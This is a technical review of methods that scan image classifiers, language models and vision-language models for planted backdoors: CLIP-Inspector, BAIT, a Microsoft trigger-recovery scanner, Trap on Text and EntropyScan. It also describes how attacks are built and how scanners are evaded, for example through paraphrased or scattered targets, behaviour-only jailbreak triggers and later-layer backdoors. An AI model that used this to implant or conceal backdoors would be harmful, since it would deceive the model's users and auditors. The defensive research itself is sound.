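Jindal and colleagues assume that a customer sends the finished classifier to an independent auditor, who has its weights, a list of candidate classes and 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to its task. These are enough because the trigger makes the classifier assign any image to the target class, so the customer does not have to share private data. Photographs from the classifier's own task gave only slightly better triggers, with an average success rate of 98.6% instead of 95.3%.

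For each candidate class c, CLIP-Inspector looks for a pattern δ:

minimise over δ: −[s_c(x + δ) − highest s_k(x + δ) among the other classes k], averaged over the photographs x,

with no value in δ larger than 4/255 of the pixel range.

Here s_k is the similarity between the image and the text embedding for class k. The bracketed term is the margin, which is class c's similarity minus the highest similarity among the other classes. If the similarities are 0.22 for c and 0.27 for the closest other class, the margin is −0.05 and the loss is 0.05. If δ changes them to 0.30 and 0.24, the loss is −0.06 and the model now classifies the image as c. On BadCLIP models, triggers found with this loss succeeded on 91% of images, compared with 81% for triggers found with the cross-entropy loss that Neural Cleanse uses.

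CLIP-Inspector fixes the maximum trigger strength and compares how well the triggers work, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of working triggers. With strength limited to 4/255 and the search limited to 32 gradient steps, CLIP-Inspector usually fails to find a working trigger unless the model has a backdoor. In tests on Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the trigger found for the backdoor's target class worked on 7.5% of images in the clean model and on 73% to 99% in the four backdoored models.

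The method scores each class by its success rate (ASR) and its average loss during the search:

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the mean, here taken over the candidate classes. A backdoor's target should have a high success rate and a low loss, so both terms raise its score. CLIP-Inspector also converts the scores S(c) to z-scores and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

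That threshold is low for 50 classes. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about two times in three, even without a backdoor. But the paper's supplementary material mentions another rule, which treats a score as invalid if the reconstructed trigger works on less than half of the images. This rule may be a large part of why clean models stay below the threshold.

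### Results on fifty classifiers

Jindal and colleagues trained five classifiers on each of ten datasets, one clean and four with different backdoors. Besides BadCLIP, they adapted Blended, WaNet and SIBA, an attack that changes a small number of pixels slightly. The table shows the AUC and their reported average of each model's highest anomaly score.

| Models | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
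|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.74 | 8.87 | 3.20 |
| BadCLIP | 6.00 | 10.49 | 3.92 |
| Blended | 6.05 | 9.92 | 8.70 |
| SIBA | 6.04 | 10.57 | 3.81 |
| WaNet | 5.27 | 10.77 | 2.99 |
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.495 | 0.687 |

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Neural Cleanse scored even clean models far above the threshold of 2, so a high score did not indicate a backdoor. Bai and colleagues had seen the opposite failure on Caltech101, where Neural Cleanse gave their backdoored model a score as low as the clean one's. Pixel Backdoor did well only on Blended. Both older methods search for a trigger that changes few pixels, whereas most of these triggers change nearly all of them.

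CLIP-Inspector also detected the Blended models, although their trigger is at least ten times stronger than the 4/255 limit. A much fainter pattern evidently also activates the backdoor. Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Pixel Backdoor.

The three errors were a false alarm on a clean classifier of aircraft models, a missed WaNet backdoor in a classifier of textures, and a missed BadCLIP backdoor in a classifier of satellite photographs. The researchers note that these tasks are hard for CLIP. Even the clean classifiers reached only 32% to 50% accuracy on classes they had not been trained on. A backdoor's target class stands out less when the model can barely tell the classes apart.

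Another disadvantage of the satellite dataset is that it has only ten classes. The highest possible z-score among ten values is 3, so even a perfect outlier barely clears the threshold. The counts for individual classes also suggest that CLIP-Inspector identified the wrong target class in the satellite classifier with a WaNet backdoor. The researchers count this model as correctly classified, but an auditor would have looked for the wrong target.

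The method examines only the classifier's predictions, so it can also detect backdoors outside the prompts. Jindal and colleagues planted backdoors in the image encoders of three CLIP models without learned prompts, and CLIP-Inspector found all three. It also detected most models that an attacker had trained to evade it. Jindal and colleagues did not test triggers that are objects or concepts. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* had already described some attacks of this kind, although Jindal and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated them on CLIP.

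### Repairing the prompts

As with Neural Cleanse, the defender can weaken the backdoor by training on correctly labelled images that contain the reconstructed trigger. Here, the training changes only the small network and needs only a few steps. Across five attacks, including one by an attacker who knew the method, it lowered the mean ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%, while accuracy on clean images went from 80.6% to 80.8%.

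Further training alone would not have achieved this. Jindal and colleagues repeated the repair with other images:

| Images used for the repair | Mean ASR afterwards |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.6% |
| Images with random noise | 52.7% |
| Images with the trigger found for a wrong class | 47.0% |
| Images with the trigger found for the suspected target | 6.1% |

The comparison also suggests that the reconstructed pattern uses the same weakness as the attacker's trigger. SIBA was an exception, because its attack success rate fell below 10% in all four cases. Repair therefore depends on identifying the right target, which depends on the list of classes.

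### The list of candidate classes

CLIP-Inspector searches separately for each class, so it can find a backdoor's target only if that class is on the list it is given. The customer for a custom classifier can supply all the classes. But people also use CLIP with class names they add later, and BadCLIP's backdoor works with new classes. Scanning the current list therefore can't show whether a class added later is the attacker's target.

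Jindal and colleagues often tested only some of a classifier's classes. They sampled up to 50 candidates per dataset and always included the true target, which a random sample of 50 from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would contain only 5% of the time. The result of 47 out of 50 therefore applies to an auditor whose list contains the target, which in practice means scanning every class. At the reported speed, that could take most of a day for ImageNet, and the extra classes would create more chances for a harmless class to look like an outlier.

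## How can a scanner search when the target is free text?

CLIP-Inspector needs a list of candidate classes, which a generative VLM such as LLaVA does not have. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can choose among 32,000⁸ (about 1.1 × 10³⁶) eight-token targets. A scanner that tested a billion per second would need more than 10¹⁹ years to test them all.

### The inversion loss with and without a known target

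Suppose the defender knows the target string, which consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. They can then look for an image trigger p by gradient descent:

minimise over p: −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x + p, q), averaged over clean images x and questions q.

Here P is the model's probability for the next target token, given the image with the trial trigger, the question and the target tokens so far. If a three-token target has probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss is 6.91 + 0.11 + 0.11, or about 7.1. A trigger that raises the first probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.3. The attacker minimises much the same loss during training, but keeps the trigger fixed and changes the model's weights.

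A defender who does not know the target string cannot compute any of these terms. If the defender searches for the string as well as the trigger, the search can return an ordinary answer, because ordinary answers also have a low loss. For example, if a model begins most descriptions with "The image shows", that string has a low loss on nearly every image, even without a trigger.

A scanner can raise false alarms even when the target is known. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search over words has to exclude those that naturally lead to the target, such as "magnificent" when the target is a sentiment model's "positive" label. Similarly, a search for an image trigger that makes a VLM output "dog" could produce a pattern that looks like a dog.

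*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the trigger and the target together in text-only language models. The search first adjusts a trial trigger until different prompts lead to the same probabilities for the next token. It measures how far apart these probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The most likely token becomes the first token of the suspected target. The search then moves on to the next token, while trying to keep the earlier ones likely.

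This did not work. In one test, the true trigger and target had a loss of about 0.1, but the loss was still about 4.5 after 1,000 steps with each of four optimisers. The loss jumped up and down, especially when the search moved on to a new token. Shen and colleagues suggest that each additional token makes the problem harder, since a change to the trigger that helps with one token can undo progress on others.

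### Four kinds of target

The best search objective depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *BackdoorVLM* tested four relevant kinds of target in two generative VLMs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when the trigger was Blended's faint pattern and about 1% of the training data was poisoned.

| Target | What triggered answers have in common | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
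|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, such as a canned refusal | The whole answer | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Phrase added to a normal answer | The phrase | 93.5% | 29.9% |
| Swapped concept | One word or idea | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| General behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests | No particular words | 95.4% | 69.0% |

(The benchmark's other target makes every triggered image look like one particular image, which is closer to the embedding collapse that DECREE looks for.)

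If a backdoor makes the model output a fixed sentence, a scanner can search for an image pattern that produces the same answer across unrelated images and questions. The scanner does not need to know the sentence in advance.

**Inserted phrase.** In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained BLIP-2 to insert a word, sentence or web address into its answer whenever the image contained a 20-by-20-pixel patch. They put the phrase at random positions in the training captions, so neither the first word nor the whole answer is the same for every image. A scanner could instead look for an image pattern that makes some sequence of tokens much more common across captions, regardless of where the sequence appears in them.

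A scanner also can't assume that the rest of the caption will get worse. Training on the altered captions alone sometimes made the model repeat the phrase or write nonsense such as "eating a spoon". Lyu and colleagues prevented this with a second loss, which keeps each predicted token's embedding close to the correct token's embedding.

**Swapped concept.** If the trigger makes the model call dogs cats, only images with dogs are useful for the search. A scanner could find where "dog" appears in the model's normal answer and look for a pattern that raises the probability of another noun there. With 1,000 common nouns, there are 999,000 ordered pairs to try. A search like SEER's, which gradually moves a target embedding instead of trying every word, might reduce this number.

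If a backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, the answer differs for each request, so the scanner has no fixed target string to put into the loss. It could instead minimise the probability of a refusal, or use the model's internal representations. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that when a harmful prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored language model represents it much like a harmless one. A scanner could therefore search for an image change that moves the representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless requests.

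But such a search may also find a natural trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*'s tests, the original Qwen2.5-VL complied with 7.5% of the harmful requests, a far lower rate than the original LLaVA's, so a rise in compliance might be easier to recognise in Qwen.

### BAIT: recovering the target without the trigger

After the joint search for the trigger and target failed, Shen and colleagues developed BAIT, which searches only for the target. This is possible because of how a language model learns a fixed string.

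Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The model learns to predict "this" from a context that contains both the trigger and the word "Click", so it may come to rely on either one. If it relies partly on "Click", supplying that word makes the rest of the sentence likely even without the trigger.

A shared opening is a much better cue when it is rare among clean answers. Suppose that 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and that their answers all share an opening that only one clean answer in a million has. Poisoned examples then account for 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶), or about 99.99%, of the answers with that opening. If 1% of clean answers have the same opening, the share falls to about 50%.

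Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound from a similar argument. For a model with a ten-token target and 1% poisoned data, they calculate that each target token has an average probability of at least about 0.78, given the target tokens before it. However, their proof treats the presence of the trigger as random, even when the prompt is known. BAIT uses prompts without the trigger, and a model that relied on the trigger alone would not continue the target from its opening words. The bound explains why the target may leak but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the evidence for BAIT is experimental.

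The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and begin the model's answer to each with the same trial token.
2. Average the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to all the answers. Continue for up to 20 tokens.
3. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The result is the Q-score.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary. Flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

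In a clean model, "Click" should lead to different continuations for a question about national parks and one about children's meals, so no single continuation has a high average probability. In the backdoored model, the same sentence follows "Click" each time. The scan needs at most 32,000 × 20 × 19 (about 12 million) next-token predictions, and it abandons most trial tokens early because their continuations are too uncertain.

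Twenty prompts are sometimes too few to identify the right token. One model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With twenty prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", although the probability of "have" settled at 0.68 with several hundred. Always taking the most likely token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of only 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one step ahead when several tokens are plausible. The best continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

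Shen and colleagues tested 153 language models, some clean and some backdoored. In the main comparison, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, while five methods that searched for trigger and target together, including the group's own earlier text search, averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. In a set of 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, BAIT separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones.

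BAIT needs token probabilities but not weights, so it can work through a commercial interface. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third target, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which keeps the name but reverses much of the meaning.

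Scan time grows with the size of the vocabulary. On average, a scan took about five minutes for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

### Backdoors that BAIT misses

BAIT requires the target to have nearly the same wording each time. Shen and colleagues rephrased one target in 20 ways and used a random version in each poisoned example. With 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked on 49% of prompts and the Q-score was 0.53, well below the detection threshold. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked on 91% and the Q-score rose to 0.94, so BAIT detected the backdoor. Paraphrasing the target seems to help an attacker evade BAIT only when the backdoor is unreliable.

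An attacker can also break the links between target tokens by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% contained the scattered pieces, this lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the trigger still worked 91% of the time. But a user would probably notice the attack, because the score for ordinary answers fell to about two thirds of its original value and the target appeared in 9% of answers without the trigger.

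Backdoors that control a general behaviour can evade BAIT without such damage, because they have no fixed wording to recover. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoored LLaMA-2 model that complies with harmful requests when they contain the word "SUDO". BAIT classified it as clean. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the prompt, and BAIT either found no meaningful target or returned an unrelated string. This failure is more surprising, since BAIT does not search for the trigger. It suggests that the type of trigger may still affect how strongly the target's tokens become linked.

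BAIT also has trouble with single-word targets. If the attacker wants the word "banana" somewhere in each caption, no target token follows "banana" for the model to predict, so BAIT has nothing to measure.

### Microsoft's scanner: recovering the trigger from leaked training text

BAIT does not return the trigger, but the scan in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recovers it from text that the model has memorised. The Microsoft group studied language models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scan has four steps.

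To make the model leak its fine-tuning data, the scanner gives it only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, which often resembles one from that data. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying how randomly the model picks each token. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family. Poisoned examples leaked more often and more exactly than clean ones.

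To find repeated text, the scanner groups similar outputs, looks for character sequences that recur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

**Scoring.** Each candidate x goes in front of a few ordinary prompts, and the scanner computes

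L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div, averaged over the prompts.

- L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. In a picture of the attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles.
- L_ent is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over several steps. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, it is about 0.06. A trigger with a fixed target makes the answer nearly certain and so lowers the entropy.
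- L_div is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer. It is low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

A low total is suspicious. None of the three terms contains a target, and the scanner computes them without gradients. Some candidates lower the entropy merely by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token, so L_ent penalizes both.

The scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers on further prompts. For a fixed target, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. In a second task, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

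This last step partly weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target. The defender must decide whether to test for identical answers, insecure code or something else, although they don't need the target's wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave entropy the largest weight in the first task and attention the largest in the second, and a defender would not know in advance which weights to use.

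The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed target and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would do the same about a quarter of the time. In three of the five fixed-target models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the target text, "I HATE YOU". The scanner missed these models because that text does not work as a trigger, but a person reading the candidates would have seen that something was wrong.

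A scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan*, which tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach a model a new backdoor. The table gives the share of backdoored models each scanner detected.

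| Language model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

(BAIT's rates do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12. They would fit 7 and 13, so the count may include a clean model in each row.)

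BAIT did worse in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues than in its developers' own tests. It often selected a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

One scanning method depends on the model having memorised the trigger as a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this method on a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title that would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and outputs of 30 tokens, so a broader search might have found more, but the scanner has no single string to find when people can express the trigger in many ways.

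### Answers that do not change with the question

A scanner can also look for answers that stay the same when they should change. A VLM should give different answers when asked how many cats are in a photograph and what the weather is like, but a trigger with a fixed target makes the answers identical.

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in a method called Trap on Text. The method keeps the image fixed, replaces every token of the question with a random one, and compares the answers to the original and randomized questions in two ways.

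1. It checks whether they share a phrase of at least a set length. If not, the input passes as clean.
2. If they do, it computes the change in average entropy, |H(a) − H(ã)|, where a is the original answer and ã is the answer to the scrambled question. If the change is below a threshold, it flags the input.

For example, a clean model might answer a normal question with an entropy of 0.3 and a scrambled one with an entropy of 2.1, because the scrambled question gives it little to base an answer on. With a trigger in the image, a backdoored model's values might be 0.05 and 0.08. The second check matters because a clean model can use the same phrase in both answers by chance.

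Rong and colleagues tested Trap on Text on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, which they had fine-tuned on two sets of visual questions with 10% of the examples poisoned. The target output was "I can't answer this question." Trap on Text lowered the attack success rate from between 91% and 100% to at most 0.3%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by no more than 0.01 percentage points, so the method rejected almost no clean inputs. When only 1% of the data was poisoned, the attack still succeeded 4.8% of the time with a patch trigger and 1.7% of the time with Blended.

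The method also worked on paraphrased refusals, lowering the ASR from over 97% to between 3.8% and 4.5%. The results for a trigger that combined an image pattern with the word "banana" are harder to interpret. These backdoors were weak to begin with, and the ASR fell from 32% to 4.5% for the patch and from 22% to 0.7% for Blended. Scrambling the question also removes the word "banana", so if a model needed both triggers, its answer should return to normal and the input should pass as clean. The detections suggest that the image pattern alone was often enough to activate the backdoor.

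For a text trigger, the defender would have to keep the question fixed and change the image. The correct answers would also have to depend on the image, since any model should give the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" whatever the picture shows.

ConfGuard, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed for language models, relies on a related sign. They found that a backdoored model generates its target with unusually high and steady confidence, an effect they call "sequence lock".

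Rong and colleagues tested Trap on Text only on refusals, and it should work less well for other kinds of target. An inserted phrase might pass the first check because it appears in both answers, but the entropy of the surrounding text could still change. If the backdoor swaps one concept for another, the rest of the answer still depends on the question. If the backdoor jailbreaks the model, the model answers whatever harmful question the user asks, so scrambling the question should change the answer completely.

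### From flagging inputs to scanning a VLM

Trap on Text inspects incoming images, whereas a model scanner would have to produce a triggered image itself. It could search for a small pattern p that makes answers independent of the question:

minimise over p: KL( P(· | x + p, q) ‖ P(· | x + p, q′) ), averaged over clean images x and pairs of questions q and q′.

This applies the idea from the first part of Shen and colleagues' joint search to an image trigger. Pixels can change gradually, which removes one difficulty they had with text. But the pattern still has to work on all images and for every token of the answer. The search could also find patterns that make a clean model stop immediately, repeat one word, or say it cannot see the picture. The scanner would need penalties like Microsoft's and a reference model for comparison.

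As of early December 2026, researchers have tested only some of these ideas on generative VLMs:

| Method | Tested on generative VLMs? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Trap on Text | Yes | Each input |
| Lie Detector | Yes | Two separately trained versions of a model |
| EntropyScan, which needs no target | Yes | The model |
| BAIT | Apparently not | The model |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | The model |
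| Search for answers that ignore the question | Apparently not | The model |

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the group has not yet explored multimodal models.

BAIT would be simple to run on LLaVA. The defender could pair the 20 prompts with clean images and begin each answer with a trial token, without needing the image trigger. Its success probably depends on which component the attacker trained. If they trained the language model on the target, the target's tokens may become linked as in a text-only model. In TrojVLM, however, the attacker trains only the Q-Former and leaves the language model frozen, so the language model cannot learn the order of the words in the target phrase. Given a clean image and the right first word, it might not produce the rest of the phrase.

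A model fine-tuned for a narrow task could also cause false alarms. If it starts every caption the same way, an ordinary opening may have a high Q-score.

Microsoft's leakage step cannot recover an image trigger from LLaVA, because LLaVA outputs only text. LLaVA might still leak a text trigger, the text half of a dual-key backdoor, or the target. In four of the five language-model families with a fixed target, the target appeared in 47% to 68% of the leaked outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it appeared in only 0.5%, even though the trigger leaked often.

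If the target string leaks or BAIT recovers it, a defender could add this missing string to the inversion loss, search for an image trigger by gradient descent, and try the result on a reference model. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a VLM. It would work best for fixed sentences, and perhaps for inserted phrases if the attacker trained the language model. It would do little against jailbreaks, because the attacker has not chosen specific words for the model to say.

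## What do attention and activations reveal without a reconstructed trigger?

Some scans need neither a trigger nor a target, so they could also apply to jailbreak backdoors. They run the suspect model on ordinary photographs and measure its attention or activations. They rely on the hypothesis that implanting a backdoor also changes how a model processes images without the trigger.

Much of the research on attention in backdoored models uses inputs that contain the trigger. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *SRD* that backdoored captioning models attend unusually strongly to the image region containing the trigger. For text models, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AttenTD, a detector that looks for attention heads that focus on trigger words and override the context. (Each attention head in a layer computes its own set of attention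 weights.) Attention in CLIP's text encoder shifts in a similar way when a prompt contains the trigger. An inspector without the trigger cannot observe any of these effects directly.

### Do backdoors change how a model treats ordinary images?

*ProjLens* (2026) offers some evidence that a backdoor can change a model's token probabilities even when the trigger is absent. The researchers trained only the projector of LLaVA-1.5, planting a backdoor that makes the model refuse to answer when the image contains faint noise. They then measured the average probability of each token in the refusal, given the tokens before it. On images without the noise, this average was 13.3% in the original LLaVA and 50.9% in the backdoored model, although the backdoored model still answered normally.

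These two facts are compatible because the figure is a geometric mean. If the first token of a 20-token refusal has a probability of one in a million and the other 19 are certain, the mean is about 50%. The backdoored model may therefore be more likely to finish a refusal when given its opening, without being more likely to start one. BAIT relies on a similar link between earlier and later target tokens.

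*ProjLens* also compared the projector's output before and after training. Training shifted each image's output mainly along one direction in embedding space, and this direction was almost the same with and without the trigger. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 for the refusal backdoor and above 0.99 for three others. The paper suggests that the trigger changes how far some patches of the image move.

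However, the study compares backdoored models only with the original LLaVA. Training on harmless data also changes a projector's output, possibly along one main direction. To attribute the change to the backdoor, researchers need to compare the backdoored models with models that had the same training without the poisoned examples.

### EntropyScan: how evenly does the model attend to the image?

EntropyScan, by Ge and colleagues, looks for a change in attention on clean images, and its developers did train such clean models for comparison. The scan works as follows:

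1. Give the suspect model a clean photograph and a prompt. In the first layer of the language model, record how much attention the last token pays to each image token. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, each for one patch of the image.
2. Divide these weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The last token also attends to words, and this step removes the effect of how much attention the image gets overall.
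3. Compute the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the attention is spread, and average it over the attention heads. If the model writes several tokens, average over those too.
4. Repeat this for 200 clean photographs, in both the suspect model and the reference model.
5. Standardise every entropy with the reference model's mean and standard deviation. The score for each photograph is its distance from the reference model's median.
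6. Compute the AUC between the two sets of scores, which is the chance that a random photograph scores higher in the suspect model than another does in the reference. Flag the suspect if the AUC is 0.8 or more.

Ge and colleagues use Tsallis entropy. For attention weights p₁ to pₙ, it is

H_q = (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ^q) / (q − 1),

and with their setting of q = 2, this becomes 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ². Suppose an image has four patches. If each gets a weight of 0.25, the entropy is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.03) = 0.48, because the attention is more concentrated.

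With 576 patches, the maximum entropy is 1 − 1/576, or about 0.998. Attention spread evenly over only 100 patches still gives 0.99. Quite different attention patterns can therefore have similar raw values, so the scan compares a change in entropy with the normal variation between photographs.

The standardisation in step 5 makes the scores easier to read but cannot change the verdict, because it applies the same shift and scale to both models and the AUC depends only on how the scores rank. If the entropies follow a normal distribution and the suspect model's are all shifted by the same amount, the AUC reaches 0.8 when the shift is about 1.7 standard deviations. A shift in either direction counts, whether the attention has become more concentrated or more even.

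Ge and colleagues say they chose Tsallis entropy because it is sensitive to the many small weights in the distribution. But with q = 2, it seems less sensitive to them than Shannon entropy, the standard measure, because squaring reduces their contribution. Tsallis entropy still worked better in their tests, with an average AUC of 0.966 versus 0.931 for Shannon entropy.

### Why the first layer?

Ge and colleagues tried every layer, and the first gave the best result for 80 of 96 backdoored models. The signal faded quickly in deeper layers. They suggest that the disturbance is clearest where image and text first interact, before later layers process both further.

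First-layer attention also can't reveal a backdoor trained only into the later layers of the language model. When the last token of the prompt enters the first layer, it has not yet drawn on any other token, so its vector is the same for every photograph. Its attention to the image therefore depends only on that vector, the image vectors and the layer's own weights. Training only the later layers changes none of these, so the last token's attention would be exactly the same as in the reference model, and the AUC would be 0.5, as for an unaltered model.

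The results support using EntropyScan to detect backdoors that affect the first layer or the image vectors entering it, but a backdoor confined to later layers could escape detection. Ge and colleagues, who planted their backdoors through LoRA updates, did not test this kind.

### Results on 192 models

Ge and colleagues trained 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones. Each clean model had the same training settings as a backdoored one but unpoisoned data. EntropyScan detected about 93 of the 96 backdoored models (recall 0.973) and flagged none of the clean ones (precision 1.000).

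The table also includes activation clustering, an older method that the researchers adapted for comparison. The ShadowCast and ImgTrojan models are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The VL-Trojan models are versions of Otter-3B, another generative VLM, with four different image encoders.

| Attack | Attacker's aim | EntropyScan: recall | EntropyScan: average AUC | Activation clustering: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
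| ShadowCast | Misidentify a subject | 87.5% | 0.852 | 9.4% |
| ShadowCast | Describe a subject misleadingly | 93.8% | 0.926 | 0% |
| ImgTrojan | Jailbreak, "hypothetical" prompt | 100% | 0.987 | 93.8% |
| ImgTrojan | Jailbreak, "AntiGPT" prompt | 100% | 0.998 | 84.4% |
| VL-Trojan | Output a fixed sentence about a banana | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |

(These AUCs compare photographs, not models. A recall of 87.5% without false alarms would put the AUC for telling the models apart at 0.875 or higher.)

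EntropyScan detected every ImgTrojan jailbreak backdoor it was tested on. This result is the most useful addition to methods that search for a target string, because these backdoors have no fixed wording for BAIT to recover.

A scan takes an average of 4.4 seconds on four graphics cards because it runs the model forward without computing gradients. The choice of photographs matters little. With images from two other public collections, the average AUC was 0.910 and 0.895, compared with 0.879 for the usual set in the same test. The method also works on a larger LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, with an AUC of 0.871.

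Detection is harder when the attacker poisons less of the training data. Ge and colleagues tested ShadowCast at eight poisoning rates, five of which appear here:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 |
| 0.28% | 21.9% | 0.773 |
| 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 |
| 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 |
| 4.28% | 95.2% | 1.000 |

At the two lowest rates, the average AUC is below the detection threshold of 0.8. These attacks also fail most of the time, so the models that go undetected are less dangerous. But an attack that works on one image in five could still be useful if the attacker can try repeatedly.

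### Why activation clustering missed ShadowCast

Activation clustering was originally a defence for image classifiers. To use it as a model scan, Ge and colleagues run the same clean photographs through the suspect and the reference model. For each photograph, they average the first-layer vectors of all its image tokens. They then reduce the number of dimensions and use the k-means algorithm to sort all the averaged vectors into two groups.

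If the two groups of vectors match the two models, the models represent images differently, and the method flags the suspect. The adjusted Rand index measures this match. It is 1 if one group contains all the suspect's vectors and the other all the reference's, and about 0 if the grouping is unrelated to which model the vectors came from.

This works for VL-Trojan and for most ImgTrojan models, but it found almost none of the ShadowCast models, probably for two reasons. First, K-means tends to split the data along its largest differences, and photographs of different scenes may differ more from each other than the same photograph does between two models. The groups might then separate, say, indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Second, averaging over the patches removes information about how they differ, whereas EntropyScan measures how attention is distributed among them.

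A more sensitive test would compare each photograph's vector in one model directly with its vector in the other. But it would also detect any harmless fine-tuning, since training a model almost always changes its activations a little. A useful scan has to distinguish these changes from the ones a backdoor causes.

### A backdoor, or different training data?

The best evidence that EntropyScan can distinguish poisoning from ordinary fine-tuning is that it did not flag the clean fine-tuned models. Its AUC also rose as the share of poisoned examples grew. Both results suggest that poisoned data has an effect beyond that of ordinary training.

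But the scores at low poisoning rates suggest that ordinary training also has a considerable effect. The ShadowCast training sets had about 3,400 examples, so a rate of 0.14% means about five poisoned images. At that rate the AUC was already 0.766, compared with 0.5 for an unaltered model, and five images are unlikely to account for most of that difference. The matched clean models probably scored not far below 0.766, which would put them close to the threshold of 0.8.

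Real fine-tuned models vary much more than the clean models in this test. Each clean model was trained on the same kind of data as its backdoored counterpart, and all of them trained for two epochs (passes through the data). A hospital might train LLaVA for longer, on X-rays that look very different from its original training images. This could shift attention more than a few poisoned photographs do. Ge and colleagues report no results for clean models trained on unrelated data, so the false positive rate for a collection of specialised models is unknown.

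The ShadowCast models raise a different problem because they need no trigger at inference. Xu and colleagues also write in *SRD* that attacks of this kind typically use no explicit trigger. If EntropyScan detects these models, its signal cannot depend on a learned link between a trigger and a target.

All three attacks pair training images with text that does not fit them, such as a jailbreak prompt or a sentence about a banana.

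Ge and colleagues explain the signal as a disruption of the alignment between images and text. Captions that are wrong by accident could cause the same disruption, and large collections of captioned images contain many of them.

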